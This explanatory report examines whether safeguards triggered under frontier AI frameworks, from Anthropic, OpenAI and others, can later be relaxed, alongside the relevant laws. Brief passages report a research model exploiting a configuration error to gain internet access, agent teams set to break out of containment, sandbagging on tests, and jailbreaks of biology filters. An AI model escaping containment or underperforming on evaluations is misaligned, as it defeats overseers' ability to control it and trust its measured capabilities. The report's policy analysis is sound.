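# Whether safeguards required by frontier AI release frameworks can ever be relaxed

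## How staged frameworks add safeguards, and what relaxing them can mean

A staged framework is a published policy in which an AI developer commits to stronger safeguards as its models reach defined levels of dangerous capability. These policies deal mostly with severe dangers: help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and automated AI research that moves too fast for humans to oversee. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as a filter that blocks certain requests, a limit on who can use the model, monitoring of what users do, or protection of the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run a copy of the model.

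METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such policy that September. Sixteen companies agreed to write one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published a policy by December 2025, and that nine of these policies contained capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which new safeguards become necessary.

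These policies are fairly clear about how safeguards are added. Developers have begun to face, in practice, the separate question of whether safeguards can later be removed, on what grounds, and by whose decision.

### From threat model to deployment

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the steps in some detail, though Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026. One example of a safeguard is the classifier Anthropic runs on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, to block help with biological weapons. The classifier is a smaller AI system that detects when a user asks for something on the restricted list, or when the model starts to produce it.

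Staged frameworks start with a threat model, an account of who could do what harm with a model's help. OpenAI's framework covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to such harm, OpenAI can measure it, and the harm would be new compared with what existing tools allow and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In biology, the main concern is a novice with basic technical training who wants to make a known weapon but lacks the know-how. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) adds state weapons programmes, which a capable model could speed up.

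The developer then turns the threat model into a capability threshold. OpenAI has two for biology. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it can give such a novice meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the upper one, Critical, if it can help experts develop dangerous new agents, or if it can carry out the whole process without people. Anthropic's policy in 2025 had two similar thresholds, one for helping people with undergraduate-level training and one for helping state programmes.

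The next step is evaluation, which OpenAI starts with automated tests. It decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. If the results are unclear, it can commission "deep dives", which include expert attempts to extract dangerous help and laboratory studies with human participants. It tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it, and treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model, with a similar mix of expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful help), automated tests, and a tabletop exercise that paired PhD-level biologists with AI experts.

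The trigger is the finding, based on the results, that puts a safeguard requirement into effect. At OpenAI, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that more study is needed. Anthropic found that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift" in biology. Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with using the tools they would have had anyway.

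Uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold can also trigger safeguards. Anthropic (2026) describes a case from February 2026 in its record of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but ruling out that the model had crossed it had become difficult and "more subjective than we would like", so it published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. If a developer applies safeguards because of such doubt while it studies the matter further, those safeguards are provisional. The question of relaxing them arises almost automatically, because further study may show that the model is below the threshold.

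Once the trigger is in place, the developer has to supply the required safeguard and show that it works. When Fable 5's biology classifier fires, the system passes the request to Claude Opus 5, a model with less biological capability. Users call this a fallback. The classifier is one of several layers of protection. Anthropic's 2024 plans also included access controls, slower and more thorough monitoring of conversations, and rapid repair when someone finds a jailbreak (a way of getting round the block). Between April and September 2026, Anthropic tested the classifiers through a series of bug bounties, which paid outsiders to find jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company also built an automated attacker and compared what it found with what the bounty hunters found.

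The decision to deploy comes last. OpenAI's advisory group judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including harmless ones. It knew the classifier was too broad, but estimated that waiting for a more precise one would delay the launch by weeks or months. In some later relaxations, a developer narrows a safeguard that it first set broadly so that it could release the model sooner.

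### Capability and risk

The thresholds describe what a model can do. What people care about is the harm likely to follow, and the two can move apart. A rough way to write the risk that a release adds is:

added risk = number of would-be attackers × chance that an attacker gets the model's help × uplift × harm from a successful attack

Only the uplift depends directly on the model's capability. Vetting users or improving a classifier lowers the chance that an attacker gets help. Better vaccines and faster outbreak detection lower the harm. A developer can therefore argue that risk has fallen even though the model is as capable as it was when it triggered the safeguards.

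Uplift is the difference between an attacker's chance of success with a model and without it, so it can fall even as the overall risk rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 2% chance of success with ordinary tools and a 6% chance with the model. The uplift is four percentage points. If a rival then publishes a model that raises the attacker's chance to 5% without the first model, the first model's uplift drops to one point. Its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists, has fallen, but the world has become more dangerous because an attacker shut out of the first model now succeeds 5% of the time instead of 2%. Whether the first developer should lower its safeguards in that situation depends on whether it has promised to control its model's marginal risk or the overall risk.

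OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, so a rival's new release cannot undo a finding made on that baseline. Other developers' models matter later, when OpenAI's advisory group weighs the background risk in judging whether safeguards suffice. They also matter under a clause that permits lower safeguards under certain conditions.

A proposal to relax safeguards can thus rest on either of two claims. The first is that the original finding was wrong and the model was never that capable. The second is that the finding was right but something else has changed, such as the users, the defences or the alternatives open to an attacker. Better tests of the model help to assess the first claim but are of little use for the second.

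### Five kinds of relaxation

Relaxation here means removing, weakening, replacing or narrowing a safeguard, or lowering the written requirement for it. People debating relaxation tend to conflate these five acts.

A developer can remove a safeguard, in whole or in part, from a model already in use. Anthropic did this in part in August 2026, when it retrained Fable 5's biology classifier on rewritten rules and cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in its own testing. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly get through, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) described the change as a rewrite and not a removal. That seems right, because Anthropic stopped blocking most of the harmless questions that it had blocked out of caution. It is harder to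 say how much protection was lost, because Anthropic gave no figure for harmful and dual-use requests (those with both good and bad applications). It reported only that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on them.

Replacing one safeguard with another may leave protection lower, higher or about the same. At launch, Fable 5 was set to give secretly degraded answers to people who seemed to be using it to develop rival AI models. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics objected mainly to the secrecy, and within about a day Anthropic switched to openly falling back to a weaker model, which kept the restriction but no longer hid it.

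A developer can relax a safeguard for vetted users without changing it for the public. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model. Anyone can use Fable 5.1. Life scientists and cyberdefenders whom Anthropic has checked can apply for Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards for their field and keeps the others. The safety of this vetted access depends on how well Anthropic checks users, because the underlying model has its full capabilities.

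Lowering the written requirement changes what the developer must do for future models, but it may have no immediate effect. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy on protecting model weights. The standard had already excluded theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The amendment extended the exclusion to sophisticated insiders generally and to all state-compromised insiders. This removed no existing protections, but it reduced the range of attackers they had to stop. Changes like this draw less notice than a new setting in a product, yet they have a wider effect because they apply to every later model. It is also not always clear whether a change tightens or relaxes a requirement. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", which could describe either a stricter or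 a looser threshold.

Lifting a pause is the last of the five. Safeguards apply before release as well as after it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* covers containment during research and close monitoring during internal use, and a halt to training is the bluntest measure at those stages. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026 after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI restarted on October 1 after patching flaws that let AI agents reach the live internet and tightening its network restrictions. It had found the flaws by setting teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments. This is also a case of replacement, because OpenAI in effect substituted better containment for the pause. The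 evidence that containment had improved came mainly from OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had themselves found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in an earlier review and had not verified the fixes.

The useful test for relaxation is whether protection has dropped for the same level of capability. A developer that releases a small, cheap model below the biology threshold without a biology classifier has not relaxed its safeguards, because it has applied the same rule to a less capable model. Mythos 5.1 was more capable in biology than Mythos 5 but still short of the next tier in Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic kept the same safeguards, which was neither a tightening nor a relaxation. Anthropic did relax its cyber safeguards. It called the 5.1 model its strongest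 yet at cyber tasks, and in the same release it began to let ordinary users of Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. This counts as a relaxation, whether or not it was justified, because Anthropic blocked less on a more capable model.

### Hosted models and published weights

All five acts differ depending on where the model runs. Fable 5 is a hosted service, so users send requests to computers that Anthropic controls, and the classifier sits between users and the model. If the August change proves to be a mistake, Anthropic can restore the old classifier for everyone.

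Publishing the weights ends that control, because anyone can then download them, run the model without the developer's classifiers, and train away its refusals. The developer cannot withdraw the copies that others have made. This was already true of GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI published in stages in 2019. OpenAI's framework accordingly treats releasing weights as a change that can call for a new assessment, even of an existing model. Its testers should then assume that an attacker can train the model further.

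Some mistakes are irreversible even when the developer hosts the model. A person who obtained dangerous instructions while safeguards were relaxed still has them after the developer restores the safeguards. Rivals can also copy some of a hosted model's abilities by training on its answers, a practice called distillation, and release the result without comparable safeguards. Still, the developer of a hosted model can relax safeguards slightly, watch what happens, and restore them if necessary. Economists call the value of being able to learn before doing something irreversible "option value", and a developer gives it all up at once by publishing the weights.

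People disagree about whether a developer that has added a safeguard under a staged framework should ever be free to relax it, and if so, on what evidence and with whose consent. One position is that a safeguard should stay in place once triggered, because removing it too early could lead to many deaths and commercial pressure will always give developers reasons to remove it. A second is that such one-way rules are a defect, because they keep mistaken findings in force, burden legitimate users and give developers a motive to avoid the trigger. A third is that a developer may relax a safeguard, but only by meeting conditions it wrote down before it wanted to use them.

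## What current frameworks and laws say about lowering safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic both explain at length in their frameworks how a finding about a model adds safeguards, but they mostly don't address how safeguards could later be lowered. Neither framework contains a true one-way trigger, meaning a promise to keep an added safeguard whatever later evidence shows. The only ground for lowering safeguards that both companies have spelled out is a rival's reckless release. It doesn't cover the more ordinary case in which the original finding was wrong.

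### When a rival builds a dangerous model

OpenAI put its clause in section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework, in the version dated April 2025. It covers the case of another developer that builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI's reasoning is that such a system raises the danger for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. If it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, on three conditions:

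1. OpenAI assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate that claim.

Read literally, the first condition is stricter than the section heading "Marginal risk" suggests, because it refers to the overall risk of severe harm. In the invented example used earlier, a rival's model gives an attacker a 5% chance of success and the first developer's model would give 6%. Opening up the first developer's model would add one percentage point, so the condition depends on whether OpenAI considers one point meaningful, and OpenAI gave no figure for that.

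The third condition sets a minimum that depends on the rival's safeguards. If the rival has none, almost any safeguard would meet it. OpenAI also did not commit to restoring its safeguards if the rival later improves its own or withdraws the model.

The timing of the public acknowledgement is also unclear, because the framework sets no date for it. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a summary OpenAI published the same day as the framework, says the company "would first" confirm that the risk landscape had changed, and lists the acknowledgement among the steps that follow. This could mean that the public would hear before any change to the safeguards took effect.

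In a footnote to version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent measures, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. It did not promise to stay safer than the other developer or to check that overall risk would not rise.

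However, the footnote was attached to the paragraph about changing the policy, which suggests that any lowering would have had to go through that process. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of implementing the policy) would have proposed the change. The board would have had to approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that also receives the company's reports on its models. Anthropic also promised to publish the new text before any change took effect. Its clause had better checks on the people applying it than OpenAI's does, although OpenAI's sets better conditions.

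Version 1 of Anthropic's framework, from September 2023, envisaged substantially loosening safeguards only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely, and only in consultation with governments. By version 2, a competitor's weaker safeguards could be enough to justify loosening them.

The February 2026 rewrite changed the structure again, separating what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In version 3.3, from May 2026, the first group includes keeping at least ASL-3 protections at the chemical and biological thresholds. ASL-3 is Anthropic's third level of safeguards, designed to withstand persistent misuse and the theft of model weights by most non-state attackers. This is the closest either company has come to a tighten-only rule, since a rival's recklessness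 no longer justifies going below that level. But the minimum applies only to models that reach those thresholds, and the policy leaves open whether a model could later be found not to have reached them. Anthropic can also amend the policy, and did so three times between the start of April and the end of May 2026. One of those revisions redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

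Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Other organisations' inaction could therefore excuse it from adding a safeguard in the first place.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account less visibly, through the baseline risk that its Safety Advisory Group considers when judging whether a release's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not explain how baseline risk should affect that judgement. If a higher baseline led the group to accept weaker safeguards, the result would be much like an adjustment under section 4.3. But the three conditions, including the public acknowledgement, apply only when OpenAI adjusts its requirements, and judging a set of safeguards sufficient may not count as an adjustment.

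### When the original finding was wrong

The texts are thinnest on the case where a developer adds safeguards and later learns that the model was never that dangerous.

Under version 2.2, Anthropic could keep a model at ASL-2, the default level, only if it showed that the model was sufficiently far below every capability threshold. Otherwise, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold, apply ASL-3, and check whether the model also needed the next level up. Anthropic accepted that it might apply ASL-3 for a substantial period to models that were not demonstrably close to a threshold. It applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 on this kind of reasoning in May 2025.

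Anthropic's policy described no step for returning a model to ASL-2, but it did not rule one out. It defined ASL-3 as the level for a model that Anthropic could not certify as suitable for ASL-2, and it allowed Anthropic to use ASL-2 safeguards when deploying or storing any model whose capabilities were far enough below the thresholds. Anthropic planned to reassess existing models as well as new ones. On the most natural reading, a model could return to ASL-2 if Anthropic later showed that the model's capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, which it had been unable to show at first. The policy did not require Anthropic to attempt this and set no timetable for it.

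Several smaller duties cover raising or maintaining safeguards, but not lowering them. Anthropic promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection, but not if the model later moved back down. It also promised to re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year to confirm that they were suitable and working. A reviewer could presumably also ask whether the model still needed them, though Anthropic did not list that question.

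OpenAI gives equally little guidance on lowering safeguards. Its advisory group makes findings for each release, so an earlier finding does not formally bind it when it assesses a new version. But the framework makes it easier to justify keeping safeguards than removing them. Because OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, a high score is strong evidence of danger, but a low score is only weak evidence against an earlier finding of danger. OpenAI has also committed to reviewing safeguards when there is reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected, but has made no such commitment for safeguards that appear unnecessary.

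OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that the company wrote to meet its legal duties, shows the same tilt. OpenAI reports there that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. When it accepts a model's remaining risk, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might stop holding, but it keeps no equivalent record of when a safeguard would become unnecessary.

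Anthropic and OpenAI both specify in advance how restrictions that stop work altogether can end. Anthropic would withdraw a model if it could not meet the ASL-3 standard even with interim measures, and could redeploy the model once it met the standard. If a model in training became as capable as one that required ASL-3 security, Anthropic would pause training until it had put that security in place and established that it was sufficient. OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development of a model that reaches Critical capability "until we have specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A company cannot plan around an indefinite halt, which may be why these clauses say how the restriction can end and the clauses on classifiers and monitoring do not.

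The halt in OpenAI's framework ends when the company has specified a standard, so ending it depends unusually heavily on what OpenAI itself writes. A separate requirement that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk during development still applies. In April 2025 OpenAI had no standard for ending the halt and expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it did not do so in time. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on September 1, 2026, designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and still linked to the 2025 framework. OpenAI described the safeguards it required for that level in the announcement itself.

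### Redrawing categories and thresholds

A developer can also change what a safeguard rule covers without changing the rule itself. OpenAI tests models and prepares safeguards for a list of capability areas, called tracked categories, which it reviews periodically or when it learns something significant. A category must meet the criteria described earlier to stay on the list, and two of those criteria are relevant to relaxing safeguards.

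The first requirement is that the harm be "net new". OpenAI leaves frontier AI out of the comparison, so rivals' models cannot stop a harm from counting as net new. Progress in ordinary tools might, because OpenAI's test is what those tools "currently" make possible, and it gives 2021 only as an example date. Anthropic's 2025 policy used a similar fixed baseline for biology, comparing an attacker who has the model with one who has the online resources of 2023.

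The second condition is that the harm must be felt immediately or be impossible to remedy. In principle, if vaccines or patches became fast enough to undo a slow-moving harm, that harm would no longer qualify. Anthropic also considered future defences when it explained why its lower weapons threshold required ASL-3, saying it saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". If such an improvement arrived, the requirement would lose part of its stated basis.

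OpenAI has already used its review to shorten the list of tracked risks. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework, saying that persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm and that other policies would cover it. It also moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of "research categories", partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. That reason concerns the difficulty of measuring the risk, and OpenAI still expected nuclear risks to be more severe than radiological ones. OpenAI must study the risks in a research category and share summaries of its findings where feasible. Research categories mostly do not carry the fixed safeguards that tracked categories do, though OpenAI kept the option of heightening safeguards for nuclear risks in consultation with the US government.

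OpenAI drew its criteria partly from Meta's Frontier AI Framework. The 2025 text of that framework reserved its highest risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. Under this definition, once a second model can enable the same outcome, neither model qualifies, and the requirement drops without anyone invoking an escape clause.

OpenAI and Anthropic also differ in who can make these changes. At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Company leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group, which cannot block a decision by delaying. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them, but leadership does not need prior approval from either. Anthropic's 2025 policy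 required the board to approve every change. Since April 2026, Anthropic's trust has also been able to request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, in which the company estimates the risk from its deployed models, and to approve the reviewer. The trust can use this review to test the evidence behind a relaxation, but the power to request it does not include a veto.

OpenAI's rules may soon change, but it is not yet publicly known whether they will become looser or stricter. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported OpenAI's announcement of the rewrite on August 18. According to Constantin, OpenAI said that most of the framework dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems it is building. The company does not appear to have published a new version by the end of November 2026, but it has published new practices, all of them stricter.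 Constantin reports that OpenAI now requires a monitoring system that uses roughly 20% extra computing power when it trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning (training by reward). In November, OpenAI described safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and a safety review that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use and from there to the public.

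On November 30 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for limits on how much smarter AI systems may become than people, and said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases. The Ukrainian news site РБК-Україна also reports, in *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, that OpenAI wants developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold. The proposal is for the whole industry and is not binding, but it treats loosening as a normal part of the scheme, which the 2025 framework did not.

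### Changing a safeguard without changing the rules

Many relaxations require no change to the written policy. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and lists refusal training, monitoring and identity checks as examples. It can replace one measure with another as long as its advisory group and leadership accept the result. In October 2024 Anthropic likewise replaced detailed requirements for ASL-3 with general standards to make its safeguards easier to adapt. Under this kind of wording, the developer largely decides whether to make a change like the retraining of Fable 5's biology classifier.

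The main limit on lowering safeguards is a duty to review them again. OpenAI's framework requires this for any significant change in how the company deploys an existing model, if the change means that the earlier report on its safeguards no longer reasonably applies. That would seem to include switching off a major filter, but it might not include a gradual loosening in which no single step is significant.

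Anthropic's 2025 policy was more exact about trusted users. The company could give them a version of a model with reduced safeguards if it first set criteria for doing so and showed that other controls, such as vetting, secure access and monitoring, provided "equivalent levels of assurance". This clause comes closest, in either company's framework, to allowing a relaxation under conditions fixed in advance. It specifies the evidence the developer needs and does not depend on what competitors do.

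### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law allows changes that weaken the framework, and they can take effect before they are published. This is less strict than Anthropic's 2025 promise to publish changes before they took effect. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's approach, so that law also relies mainly on disclosure.

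Developers must follow their published frameworks, so one that relaxes a safeguard its framework specifically requires must first change the framework or risk a penalty. This duty also gives developers a reason to write frameworks in general terms, which leave them less to change and justify.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes a little further. The Code is voluntary, but it sets out a way to comply with the binding duties in the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs it must keep a changelog explaining how and why it has changed its framework, and must give the EU's AI Office the updated version within five business days. The framework must also remain state of the art, and the developer must find the remaining risk acceptable before going ahead. A weaker framework can meet these last two requirements, but the developer needs an argument that it does, which a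 regulator can read.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), introduced on May 28, sets out company procedures for following both sets of rules. OpenAI presents material updates to a board committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary for oversight, and publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days. For models covered by the AI Act, OpenAI also commits to updating a model's report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". The framework's examples are further training, new uses that raise the risk, and serious incidents. It does not list removing a safeguard, although that could clearly have the same effect. It also has no equivalent of the clause on rivals' releases.

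The law also constrains OpenAI by covering more than the company's own Preparedness Framework does. For legal purposes, OpenAI counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The legal document also covers harmful manipulation, including influence operations, about a year after OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework. A company therefore can't end its legal duties on a risk by dropping that risk from its own framework. The protection against manipulation is thin, though, since OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and relies mostly on monitoring after release.

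The table sets the main provisions side by side. Anthropic's version 2.2 is no longer in force, but it contains the fullest procedure.

| Document | Ground allowed for lowering | Who decides | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, section 4.3 | A rival's High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, subject to three conditions | Chief executive or delegate, on the advisory group's recommendation; the board can reverse | An acknowledgement of the adjustment, and information showing that its safeguards still exceed the rival's |
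| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, category review | A risk no longer meets the five criteria | As above | No specific duty |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures | Board, after consulting the trust | The revised policy before it takes effect, a changelog, and an acknowledgement of the overall risk from AI |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.3 | Competitors' conduct does not justify going below ASL-3 at the chemical and biological thresholds | Anthropic; the trust can request outside review of Risk Reports | Policy changes, logged on a public page and in the policy's changelog |
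| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | None stated; OpenAI may update the document | OpenAI, with oversight by a board committee and the Irish subsidiary's board | Material changes and reasons, within 30 days |
| SB 53 (California) | No restriction on grounds | The developer | The changed framework and a justification, within 30 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Any, if the framework stays state of the art and the remaining risk is acceptable | The developer | A changelog with reasons, given to the AI Office with the updated framework within five business days |

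## The case that safeguards should only tighten

Almost nobody defends a rule that a safeguard, once added, must stay forever. The people who come closest are critics of weakened commitments, many of them writing on the forum LessWrong or for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI. Most of them defend a strong presumption against weakening commitments, and want developers that weaken them anyway to face consequences. Their arguments are still relevant to one-way triggers, because each of them, taken to its extreme, would justify a trigger that never resets.

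Much of the debate dates from February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to pause if the required protections weren't ready in time, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. So the critics were mostly objecting to a looser written requirement, and they said little about removing a classifier from a particular model. Their reasons don't always apply to that case.

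The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), judged that "essentially no one" wanted Anthropic to pause when pausing made no sense, merely to keep its promises. This is his impression, not a survey result, but the critics' own statements fit it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, though he also thought the company should answer for breaking a promise. A commenter called aysja, in the LessWrong discussion of the change, had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but objected to the removal of the whole structure of "if the model can do this, then we must do that". Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, published by MIRI, ask developers to estimate the total risk in numbers and update the estimates as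 understanding improves, which could move them up or down.

The purest statement of the tighten-only view comes from an opponent, Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of its policy and defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He describes people who don't trust companies, place no value on business goals, and therefore want as many good-seeming measures as possible "set in stone", though he apologizes for oversimplifying. He grants that flexible policies leave room for motivated reasoning, but thinks being stuck with a bad rule is often worse.

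### An ability once shown stays shown

Suppose a tester gets a model to correctly explain a difficult step in making a pathogen. The model evidently has this ability, and it keeps it because its weights don't change afterwards. If a second tester fails to get the same answer, that mostly shows that they were less skilled or less lucky. OpenAI already treats test results as lower bounds, and Collman and colleagues call the opposite reading a dangerous mistake. They add that a capable model may deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. On this view, testing can add to the evidence that a model is dangerous but never quite establish that it is safe, although trials with human participants can test that claim.

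A model could also become more dangerous after its release without anyone changing it, because users may find new ways to draw out its abilities. Collman and colleagues give the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to reason step by step. It drew out abilities that people had thought existing models lacked. A safeguard that stayed the same could therefore protect less each year, and the developer would have to keep tightening it to maintain the same level of protection.

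The evidence that attackers in particular keep getting better is thinner. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Habryka estimated that about ten hours of effort will jailbreak basically any model, though he admitted he had spent perhaps five hours thinking about the subject. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied that Habryka's main example concerned sarin, a chemical weapon that Anthropic had explicitly excluded from its protections. One of the researchers behind that example then said that they had later got past the biology filters too, he thought with about 40 hours of work, and that Anthropic patched the hole after they reported it. That looks more like both sides improving than like safeguards steadily weakening.

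A more basic problem is that many triggers aren't based on a demonstrated ability. Claude Opus 4 got its ASL-3 protections because Anthropic could not rule the danger out. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, even after a well-resourced randomised trial. Nobody had shown an ability that could "stay shown". For a provisional activation like this one, the lower-bound argument justifies demanding a lot of evidence before removing the safeguard, but it doesn't justify refusing to consider that evidence.

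Even in a real demonstration, the tester usually sees only the model answering a question. The developer infers from this that a novice with the model could carry out a laboratory task. That inference can turn out to be wrong, even though the fact that the model answered the question will not change.

Collman and colleagues make a better argument about how developers handle mistakes. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to investigate and overrule an alarming test result but gave it no way to notice when a test had missed a danger. Anthropic's policy from the same year likewise let the company decide that a test had been too conservative and write a new one. If tests raise false alarms as often as they miss dangers, a developer that re-examines only the alarms will correct the errors that cost it money and leave the ones that endanger other people, so over time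 it will end up with too few safeguards.

Refusing to revisit any alarm would stop that drift, but it would leave both missed dangers and false alarms uncorrected. Searching equally hard for both kinds of error would also stop the drift, and would correct some of them. Collman and colleagues lean towards the second approach. They ask developers to publish how likely each kind of error is and what trade-off between them they would accept.

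### Harm that nobody can undo

Collman and colleagues begin by observing that most human projects have bounded results. A bridge collapse can kill people, but it won't kill a billion. They think frontier AI has no such limit short of human extinction. An unnecessary safeguard seems harmless by comparison, since it only reduces revenue, uses some computing power and frustrates the legitimate users it blocks. If leaving out a necessary safeguard can do unlimited harm and adding an unnecessary one does little, a developer should accept a great many unnecessary safeguards to avoid missing a necessary one.

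In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out a more careful version of this reasoning. They considered whether to develop a natural area when the value of preserving it is still unknown. Development is permanent, but a preserved area can still be developed later. They showed that if the decision-maker expects to learn more, keeping the choice open has a value, called option value, that a comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. This is true even if the decision-maker is not risk-averse. Claude Henry similarly found that year that people who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible course too often.

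An example with invented numbers applies this to safeguards. Removing a safeguard saves 2 units in each of two periods. The model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case removal leads to a loss of 30 units. The developer can remove the safeguard now, or keep it for one period, find out whether the model is dangerous, and then decide whether to remove it.

| Choice | Result if the model is safe (90%) | Result if it is dangerous (10%) | Average |
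|---|---|---|---|
| Remove now | 4 | 4 − 30 = −26 | 1 |
| Wait one period, remove only if safe | 2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Never remove | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the safeguard now is worth 4 − 3 = 1 on average, so a developer that considered only this figure would remove it. Waiting is worth more, 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, because the developer gives up the first period's saving but never suffers the loss.

Delaying the removal of a safeguard is the best option, and making the safeguard permanent is the worst. Option value favors delay because the developer can still remove the safeguard later. A one-way trigger rules out later removal, so it loses that value.

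The result also depends on the developer learning something during the first period. If it doesn't, it faces a remaining saving of 2 against an expected loss of 3, so it keeps the safeguard and ends up with nothing, which is worse than having removed it at the start. This is a problem for anyone who also holds that no test can ever show a model to be safe, because on that view there is nothing to wait for. They have to argue instead that the expected loss exceeds all the savings from the outset. With a loss of 60 instead of 30, for example, removing the safeguard now is worth 4 − 6 = −2, and if nobody will ever learn more, the developer should keep it for good.

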